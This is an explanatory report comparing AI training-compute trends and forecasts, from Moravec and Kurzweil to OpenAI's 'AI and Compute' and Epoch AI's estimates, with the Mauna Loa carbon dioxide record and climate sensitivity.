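# Compute trends and scaling laws as AI's counterpart to the Keeling curve

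## The carbon dioxide record and what made it evidence

Since about 2018, researchers have charted how much computation goes into training artificial intelligence (AI) models and how fast the models' performance rises from year to year. They have also fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Before then, people who argued about the dangers of advanced AI had hardly any measurable trends. Some writers now compare these AI trends with the Keeling curve, the continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, which the American chemist Charles David Keeling began in 1958. How good the comparison is depends on what the Keeling curve is and why people came to believe it, so the report covers the climate record before the AI trends.

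### Measurements at Mauna Loa

Scientists had measured carbon dioxide in air long before Keeling, but only here and there. In 1938 the engineer and amateur meteorologist Guy Stewart Callendar compared readings from Kew, in London, which averaged 274 parts per million (ppm) for 1898 to 1901, with readings from the eastern United States, which averaged 310 ppm for 1936 to 1938. He correctly concluded that human emissions were raising the level, but few scientists believed him. His data were patchy and came from two places at different times, so a sceptic could attribute the difference to location or technique.

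Keeling spent much of his early effort working out which air to measure. At Big Sur in California, in the rain forests of Washington State and in the mountain forests of Arizona, he found that carbon dioxide builds up at night, when plants and soils release it, and that its level in afternoon air is close to the average for the free atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere. Mauna Loa suited him because it was far from any continent and had no vegetation near the observatory, which stands at about 3,400 metres. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, the US Weather Bureau paid for infrared gas analysers there and at the South Pole. The first Mauna Loa reading, on 29 March 1958, was 313 ppm, according to *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) from UC San Diego, which houses Keeling's institution, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography.

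In the data, the carbon dioxide level peaks in May, falls through the northern growing season as plants absorb the gas, reaches a low in September and climbs again as leaves decay, a swing of about 6 ppm. Each year's average is also higher than the last. In his first article on the series, in 1960, Keeling was sure of the seasonal cycle and offered the worldwide rise only as a possibility. His caution makes sense given how small the rise was. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues and published by the UK's Met Office, gives an average rise of 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s. That is about a seventh of the seasonal swing, so someone who took a few samples in scattered months would have seen mostly the seasonal cycle.

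The annual mean for 1959 was 315.98 ppm, and for 2023 it was 421.08, in the table that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2024), publishes. For 2025 Betts and colleagues give 427.0 ppm, from Scripps data with a provisional figure for December. The level has therefore gone up by 35% in 66 years, and the climb has steepened, from 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s to 2.41 in the 2010s and 2.61 between 2020 and 2025. The monthly average for May 2026 was 432.0 ppm. For scale, bubbles of old air in Antarctic ice put the level between roughly 180 and 300 ppm for most of the past 800,000 years, according to Our World in Data's *How do we track a changing climate?*

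NOAA started its own measurements at the observatory in May 1974, and the two series have run in parallel since. Their yearly averages agree closely, and NOAA uses the spread of the differences between them, 0.12 ppm, as the uncertainty of the annual mean. This is roughly a twentieth of one recent year's rise. According to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026), staff average hourly values into daily and then monthly ones, using only the hours when clean "background" air reaches the instruments. They treat the latest year as preliminary until they have recalibrated their reference gases. When Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022 and lava buried the access road, the measurements moved to Maunakea, about 21 miles to the north, and returned the following July.

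### Climate sensitivity

The precise record of rising carbon dioxide mattered largely because, when it began, scientists already knew what the gas does. In 1979 Verner Suomi, who chaired the US Climate Research Board, wrote that scientists had known "for more than a century" that changes in the make-up of the atmosphere affect how much of the sun's energy it traps.

What remained open was the size of the effect, and scientists summarise it in one number. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause. "Eventual" means after the oceans have caught up, which takes decades or longer. To a good approximation every doubling adds the same amount, so that

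eventual warming = S × log₂(C / C₀),

where S is the climate sensitivity, C₀ the starting concentration and C the new one. The global average in 2025 was 425.6 ppm, 53% above the pre-industrial level of about 278, according to the Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils*. That is 0.61 of a doubling. If S is 3 °C, today's carbon dioxide alone would in the end bring a little over 1.8 °C.

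The 3 °C figure dates from July 1979, when nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a week at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, at the request of the White House science office. They reviewed other groups' calculations from three-dimensional computer models of the atmosphere and checked them against simpler models. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, explains that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of net heating per square metre, a figure they thought accurate to within 25%. The warmer air then holds more moisture, which absorbs still more heat. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5 °C of warming. The group searched for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible, found none, and settled on 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way.

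The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave that range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in its 2013 report, without a best estimate. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, part of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, gives the current best estimate of 3 °C, with a "likely" range (at least 66% probability) of 2.5 to 4 °C and a "very likely" range (at least 90%) of 2 to 5 °C.

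Warming since 1979 has roughly matched that year's estimate. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* reports that over the four decades after the Woods Hole meeting, carbon dioxide rose by about 21% and the global temperature by about 0.66 °C, which fits a sensitivity of about 2.5 °C. The match is encouraging, but it isn't a measurement of S, because other greenhouse gases also warmed the planet over those years, particle pollution cooled it, and the oceans delayed some of the warming. Some of the agreement may come from errors that cancel.

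The Woods Hole group took the future level of carbon dioxide as given and asked only what would follow from it, because it did not consider itself competent to predict how much fuel people would burn. Its background chapter did calculate that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing at 4% a year, 15 to 20 years later at 2%, and not until well into the twenty-second century if fuel use stayed flat. In 2025 the level was only 53% above the pre-industrial one, so it will not double by 2030. This limit on the question matters for any later attempt to copy the climate case, because the physics has held up well, while the timing always depended on what people chose to do.

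### From the record to policy

The curve alone did not produce policy. It had been climbing for 21 years by the time of the Charney study, and Suomi warned in the study's foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Congress responded with the Energy Security Act of 1980, which called on the National Academy of Sciences for a fuller assessment, and the Academy's committee delivered one in 1983. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992 and, in 2015, on the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming to 1.5 °C.

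Through all of this, the carbon dioxide level kept rising. Betts and colleagues compare the rise with three IPCC scenarios that have at least an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. Those scenarios allow a rise of 1.33 to 1.79 ppm a year in the 2020s, but the observed rise so far is 2.61 ppm a year. Judged by what emitters did next, the record's effect was slow at best. But it settled whether the level was rising, which let people argue about the remaining questions.

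Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, extended the comparison to AI in a 2026 essay. He calls global monitoring of temperature and carbon dioxide (the Keeling curve) the foundation of modern climate policy, and he wants measurements that would serve a similar purpose for AI. He argues that carbon dioxide was a natural thing to track because the causal chain from emissions to warming was clear, but he finds it "less obvious" what to track for AI. The two candidates he suggests are a chart from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves, and the growth of training computation, which the research organisation Epoch AI tracks.

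Steinhardt doesn't claim that a curve is enough, and his climate examples show why it isn't. A public record helps people set strategy, but getting a company to stop a specific leak took satellite images that tied the methane to its operator, and fuel-economy rules took a machine that could test any car the same way each time. He thinks cheap wind and solar power probably did more to cut emissions than any measurement. So even a perfect AI counterpart to the Keeling curve would do only one of several jobs, though arguably the one that has to come early.

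### Five features of a strong record

Steinhardt's phrase "less obvious" doesn't specify what an AI series would need to be equally strong evidence. Five features made the Mauna Loa record strong evidence. The list is this report's own, and others might divide it differently.

- It tracks *one physical quantity*. A reading in ppm is a count of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air. Nobody has to choose weights or decide which tests to include. Climate scientists follow temperature, ocean heat and snow cover as well, but they keep those as separate series.
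- *People who do not produce the carbon dioxide measure it.* Scripps and NOAA sample the air and publish the result, and no oil company has to disclose anything for the next point to appear. Who pays them, and how reliably, is a matter of its own.
- They have kept up *one calibrated method for decades*. A reading from 2026 and one from 1976 are on the same scale, because both groups check their instruments against reference gases, and against each other.
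- There is *a known link to harm*, with climate sensitivity as its measure. Sixty-eight years of equally careful argon readings from the same mountain would interest a few specialists. Whether AI has any counterpart to climate sensitivity is a much harder matter.
- *The record does not drive what it records.* Nobody burns more coal to keep up with the Keeling curve. Publishing it may persuade people to burn less, which is much of the reason to publish it, but a forecaster who extends the line needn't worry that the forecast itself is pushing the line up.

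These features don't all have to be perfect. In 1938 Callendar had a physical quantity, independent measurements and a plausible link to warming, and his chart had no effect on the atmosphere. But he lacked a sustained method of measurement, and that was enough for his colleagues to set the finding aside. The link to harm could be imprecise, though. For more than thirty years the top of the official range for climate sensitivity was three times the bottom, yet governments still signed a treaty, presumably because even the bottom of the range wasn't zero.

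A record with these features also lets outsiders check forecasts. In February 2026 Betts and colleagues predicted a May peak of 432.2 ppm, give or take 0.6, and Scripps reported 432.0. Betts and colleagues' published comparison of earlier forecasts shows that the annual rises in 2023 and 2024 both exceeded the top of the forecast range, and that the 2025 rise was again above the central estimate but within the range. They suggest that something besides the El Niño cycle in the Pacific, which their method already includes, may be affecting the annual rises.

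### Units for the AI series

In the AI charts, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train an AI model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it does well on its training data. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude.

Doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If something grows by a factor g every year, its doubling time in months is

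12 × log 2 / log g.

Steinhardt quotes Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of roughly four to five each year, which means it doubles about every five to six months. At that pace, training compute would rise 35% in a little over two months, while carbon dioxide took 66 years to rise by the same percentage.

Growth this fast is hard to show on a linear scale like that of the Keeling curve. Suppose a leading model uses 10²⁴ FLOP and the figure grows fivefold each year, reaching about 3.1 × 10²⁷ after five years. On a linear scale, the first few points would lie nearly flat along the bottom of the chart, with the starting value at about a three-thousandth of the final height. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ takes up as much room as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight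 line whose slope gives the growth rate. In this example, the line rises 0.7 of an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten about every 17 months.

The same axis makes errors look small. If an estimate of a model's training compute is twice the true value, the point moves up by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, less than half of one year's growth, and a reader may not notice. The same proportional error at Mauna Loa would put the 2025 average at 854 ppm instead of 427.

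## Charts of computer power, 1965 to 2010

Engineers were fitting straight lines to hardware trends on logarithmic axes decades before anyone measured the compute used in AI training. The best-known line comes from *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), a trade magazine article by Gordon Moore, then research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one chip makes each of them cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975.

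Moore had only five data points, according to EEJournal. In 1975 he reported that the yearly doubling had held and predicted that it would slow to one every two years. The average rate since then has been close to his prediction, according to Chip History's *Moore's Law 101*. The name "Moore's law" stuck, although it is a trend. Chipmakers also adopted it as a target, so the forecast helped bring about the growth it described.

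Moore's article does not mention intelligence. Using a chip trend to predict when machines would reach human level also required an estimate of how much computing a human mind takes.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, became interested in computer power because his robots' vision was too slow. His doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field lacked theory, but Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too weak. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first put the brain at 10¹² operations per second, by estimating its switching operations and comparing them with those of computer circuits. In 1974 he believed that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that powerful in about ten years.

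For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he tried something more careful, starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do similar work. He set out the steps in full, with revised figures, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998):

1. The retina reports about a million edges and movements at a time, roughly ten times a second.
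2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

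Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume as the retina. Nobody had measured that. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called the step a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. The 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by those counts would have put the brain at 10¹², a hundredth of the paper's estimate.

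Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible. But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so the check shows only that the estimate isn't absurd.

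Moravec then compared the brain figure with the price of computing by plotting how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The doubling time fell from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. A 1997 personal computer provided a little over 100 MIPS, which was short of the brain figure by a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. Closing that gap would take 20 years at one doubling a year, or 30 at one every 18 months. He concluded that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. *Mind Children*, using the lower brain figure, had predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

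These dates were for hardware. In the preface to his 1998 book *Robot*, Moravec put "humanlike competence" in thousand-dollar computers forty years away, around 2038 (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*).

### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built early speech and text recognition systems, brought this kind of chart to a much larger audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶, kept the date, and predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. He predicted that the "singularity", when machine intelligence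 would transform human life beyond recognition, would come in 2045. He also argued that the growth rate was itself growing, across every technology from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and called this the law of accelerating returns.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), compared several brain estimates, and the table sets his range beside the others.

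| Author and year | Brain, operations per second | Method | When the hardware arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations | About ten years, with a budget of billions |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neurons | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | Cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Retina, or signals between neurons | Between 2004 and about 2025 |
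| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Connections between neurons | $1,000 machine by about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Function of brain regions | $1,000 machine by about 2020 |

Shane Legg, then a researcher at University College London and later a co-founder of DeepMind, extended a different trend in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). He plotted 50 years of speeds for the world's fastest supercomputers on LINPACK, a standard test of solving a large set of equations, and projected about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. In the same post he forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability in all areas. His most likely date was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

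Legg thought computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was finding the right algorithms, though more power would make the search easier. For the algorithms, he relied on talks with neuroscientists and on a guess that machine learning would produce a substitute for the brain's cortex within ten years. *Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi 2024), a policy study, roughly reads the date off the chart and credits Legg with the insight that intelligence is a function of computing power, which is nearly the reverse of his conclusion. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, objected that 90% confidence in so narrow a window needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he had asked gave similar dates, and he conceded that his choice of people was probably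 biased.

### Why the charts carried little weight

The charts measured the computers that anyone could buy, but AI researchers mostly weren't buying the fast ones. Moravec himself wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the best-funded AI groups had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $1 million machines in the 1970s, and that by the late 1980s researchers worked at $10,000 workstations. Budgets fell about as fast as computers improved, so the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold. Anyone who used the hardware chart to gauge AI progress would have expected enormous gains over those years, even though the computer power available to AI programs barely changed. From 1990 that power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec credited this with the new successes in reading text, recognising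 speech and driving. His 1-MIPS figure describes the speed of typical machines, and researchers had still not counted the computation used to train any particular system.

The table's estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, a factor of 100,000, whereas the official range for climate sensitivity spanned a factor of three. Exponential growth makes this uncertainty less damaging, because a factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings, or 17 years if computers double in power every year and 33 if they double every two. That could still be most of a career, and the calculation assumes that a machine with the brain's computing power would think like a brain. Forecasters returned to brain estimates in 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra made them part of a much more elaborate model.

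The charts also didn't show how much capability rises with computing power, which would be the counterpart to climate sensitivity. An estimate of the brain's computing power gives a single threshold and doesn't show what a machine can do with a tenth or a hundredth of it. Moravec made a start on this for robot vision, where 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road, but he admitted that the data faded above 10,000 MIPS. Chess was the best case because players have numerical ratings. Between 1956 and 1997, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 to over 2700 while the number of positions they could examine grew ten-million-fold, a gain of about 270 points for each tenfold increase. But programmers also improved the methods, and nobody could say how quickly ability in conversation or science would rise with computing power.

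The people who drew the charts weren't trying to warn anyone. Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity. When the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accused him of describing genocide, he answered that no species lasts forever, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), which reports on a *New York* magazine profile of Moravec. *Mind Children* got a favourable review in *The New Yorker* but little other attention. His 1998 paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which few policymakers are likely to have read. As late as 2009, Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term "AGI" in their papers for fear of looking like cranks.

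### Lanier, Allen and Kurzweil's reply

The best-known objections concerned software. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, argued in his essay *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000) that programs had not improved the way chips had. In his view, programs grew slower and more bloated as hardware got faster, and large ones stayed brittle, so he saw no reason to expect a mind to emerge from cheaper processors. Kurzweil answered that software was improving too. In his 2005 book he pointed to speech recognition programs, which cost $5,000 with a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985 and $50 with a 100,000-word vocabulary in 2000.

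Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific case in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They granted that the hardware might arrive, but argued that writing the software would first require a scientific understanding of how human thought works, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. Each discovery about the brain reveals more to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They also noted that the law of accelerating returns only generalises from past trends, which may stop.

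In his published reply, Kurzweil said that individual projects are unpredictable but their combined result can be regular, just as a gas obeys simple laws although its molecules move at random. He argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact because the genome that encodes it is. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speed-up, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

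This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that algorithms don't improve, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves. Researchers already knew how to solve planning problems and only needed to do it faster, whereas in 2011 nobody had even a slow method for general intelligence. Kurzweil and Allen both assumed that the software would come from studying the brain. They look wrong about that so far, since the systems that have come closest to general ability learned from large amounts of text and owe little to neuroscience.

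### How the dates turned out

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that ran at over 10¹³ operations per second. That matched his 1988 figure for the brain several years before his 2010 deadline. In 2009 Legg noted that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could reach about 10¹³ on matrix arithmetic. By 2025 a single graphics card costing about $2,000 could do 10¹⁴, Moravec's 1998 figure. Legg's supercomputer forecast was about two years too early, as the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ on LINPACK did so in 2022. Kurzweil's forecast was much further off. In 2020, $1,000 spent on graphics cards bought roughly 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, hundreds of times less than his brain figure.

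The predicted computing power arrived without human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, counts Moravec's 2010 date as a failed forecast of human-level AI, according to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page that draws on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That seems a little unfair, because the date was for a $10 million supercomputer, and Moravec wrote in 1998 that nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person. He expected AI to arrive only once the hardware was cheap, and his forecast looks better on that reading. Neural networks trained on graphics cards began to win image recognition contests in 2012, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022, within the decade he had named.

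One of Kurzweil's successes was his 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000. In 2010 he scored his own predictions at 86% accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that some independent scorers rated him much lower. Moravec's clearest miss was the household robot, which he had hoped would develop from the delivery and cleaning machines of the 1980s. He had also listed social interaction, along with locomotion and hand-eye coordination, among the last human skills that machines would match, but machines could converse fluently well before a robot could reliably clear a table.

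Nobody can yet judge whether the main forecast dates were right. Legg's interval runs to 2036, and he predicted in the same post that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. Asked in 2026 whether his 1988 forecast still held, Moravec said things were more or less on track. He had expected engineers to write the separate parts of a machine mind by hand, and in the 1980s he thought neural networks were a dead end, though Geoffrey Hinton was working on them metres from Moravec's office.

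## Measuring the computation used in training, from 2018

Moravec and Legg charted the computers that existed. On 16 May 2018 the AI company OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which charted the computation that researchers had actually used to train particular systems. In it, Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic) wrote that better algorithms, more data and more compute drive progress. Algorithms and data are hard to track, but they called compute "unusually quantifiable", so they could measure at least one input to progress.

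Amodei and Hernandez counted the compute used to train each model, which they thought was the measure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. They considered the speed of a single chip and the size of the largest data centre irrelevant, because engineers could not yet make thousands of chips work efficiently on one model.

### Two ways to count

"AI and Compute" measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. The analysis covered systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. It used two estimation methods, and applied both to AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012.

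1. *Count the operations.* Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion add-multiplies, each of which is two FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, so each image costs about three times as much as a single forward pass. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Multiplying all this together gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by OpenAI's figures (the rounded inputs here give slightly more), or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.
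2. *Start from the hardware.* AlexNet's developers wrote that training took five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33% of it. Two cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 comes to about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two answers are about 7% apart. The gap was wider for other systems, such as a Google project that trained 12,800 candidate networks to find a good design, for which the methods gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. For Google's translation system, the available training time was for a much smaller dataset than the one used for the final product, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied their estimate by about 32, the geometric midpoint of a range from 10 to 100. They checked most of their figures with the researchers who had built the systems, and aimed to be accurate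 within a factor of 2 to 3.

Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. The best-fitting line doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted that version a day later. Both figures are roundings of the fitted value, 3.43. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. Before 2014 most of the systems on the chart trained on one to eight graphics cards, and by 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100.

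### The argument from the trend

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost and physics to stop the growth eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use straight away, a warning that had not accompanied the earlier hardware charts.

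The argument depends on more compute bringing more capability. In 2018 OpenAI's only support for this was its observation that it seemed to happen predictably within many domains of the time. OpenAI's own appendix complicates the argument by listing important results that used little compute. One is the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are built. It has probably mattered more than AlphaGo Zero, though training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

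In November 2019 OpenAI added ten older systems to the chart, going back to the perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s. The compute used in training had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. OpenAI aimed only for order-of-magnitude estimates for the older systems. It also noted that the "AI winters", when interest in the field collapsed, had little effect on the trend. This isn't very surprising, because much of the investment of the 1980s went into expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, need no training and aren't on the chart. Moravec's recollection that AI programs ran at about the same speed from 1960 to 1990 is harder to reconcile with a steady two-year doubling. Longer training runs might explain the difference, but with so few points, each uncertain by a factor of ten, a flat stretch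 would also be easy to miss.

### Carey's sums

Two months after OpenAI's post, the researcher Ryan Carey worked out how long anyone could afford the trend. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, combined the growth in compute with the fall in its price:

- Compute for the largest experiment rose tenfold about once a year, while the price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
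- AlphaGo Zero had cost something like $10 million, including trial runs.
- A large technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. Costs would reach that level in 3.7 to 4.6 years.
- The US government might spend 1% of the country's annual output, as it did on the Manhattan Project. That was $200 billion, and costs would reach it in 4.9 to 6 years.

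If specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three to four years. Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years unless AI itself transformed the economy.

Carey also asked what the trend would reach before it ended, using estimates of the brain's computing power like Moravec's. He considered an AI that learned as efficiently as a person and needed as much compute as a brain uses in 18 years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the median of the estimates he used, that is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in three and a half years. At the lowest estimate, which he attributed to Moravec, it is only 200 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had already used 1,860, and it could only play Go. So either the low estimate was wrong or, more likely in Carey's framing, nobody had a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's.

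Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a more confident conclusion from the trend, arguing that AGI might be near. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five years on proven hardware. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, objected that one could just as easily read the data the opposite way. If recent progress depended on a rise in spending that, by Carey's calculations, had to end soon, progress might slow once spending stopped rising.

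Brockman's forecast failed. Five more years of tenfold annual growth would have raised the record from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to about 10²⁸ in 2023. The largest 2023 model for which Epoch AI had an estimate was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 300 times less. Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, though it ended long before anyone spent $20 billion on a training run. He had called his dates upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner.

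### A stall, or three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who added seven newer systems to OpenAI's original 15. He argued that growth had stalled right after OpenAI published its post. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the largest training run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The two systems were about 31 months apart, and doubling every 3.4 months would have increased compute more than 500 times over that period. Lyzhov put the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 at over two years, slower than Moore's law.

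Sevilla and colleagues tried to settle the matter with more data. They collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, each of which had advanced the state of the art and was also notable in some way, for instance through more than 1,000 citations. They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods, counted only the final training run, and split the history into three trends:

- From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months (19 systems, 95% interval 17 to 29 months).
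- From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months among systems of ordinary scale (72 systems, 4.3 to 9 months).
- From September 2015 to 2022, it doubled every 9.9 months among a group of unusually large systems (16 systems, 7.7 to 17 months).

The large systems, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, came from big companies and started two to three orders of magnitude above the others. On this account, Amodei and Hernandez found such a steep line because they fitted one trend to two groups, and their chart ended just after the large group appeared.

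The weak point is that Sevilla and colleagues picked the members of the large group by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. Moving the cut-off made little difference to the doubling times, but they said they weren't confident in the distinction between this group and the other models. The same data also fit a single trend that slowed after 2017.

They also calculated the doubling time for the period OpenAI had studied, using all 31 of their systems between AlexNet and the end of 2017. The result was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the earlier result did not come from bad counting. Extending the period to February 2022 was enough to lengthen the doubling time to 5.7 months.

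In 2024 Epoch AI, which maintains and has greatly expanded the same dataset, estimated growth among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018 if AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two Go programs from 2017, were excluded, and by a factor of 3.3 if they were included. Unlike most other large systems, both programs used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster in a trend that ends in 2017 and slower in one that starts that year.

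The table gives some of the results as doubling times, with Epoch AI's yearly rates converted.

| Systems in the fit | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
| 31 milestone systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 93 milestone systems | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
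| 15 unusually large systems | December 2017 to February 2022 | 8.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Largest systems | 2018 to 2020 | Over 2 years | Lyzhov |
| Ten largest at release, without two Go programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest at release, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 7.0 months | Epoch AI |

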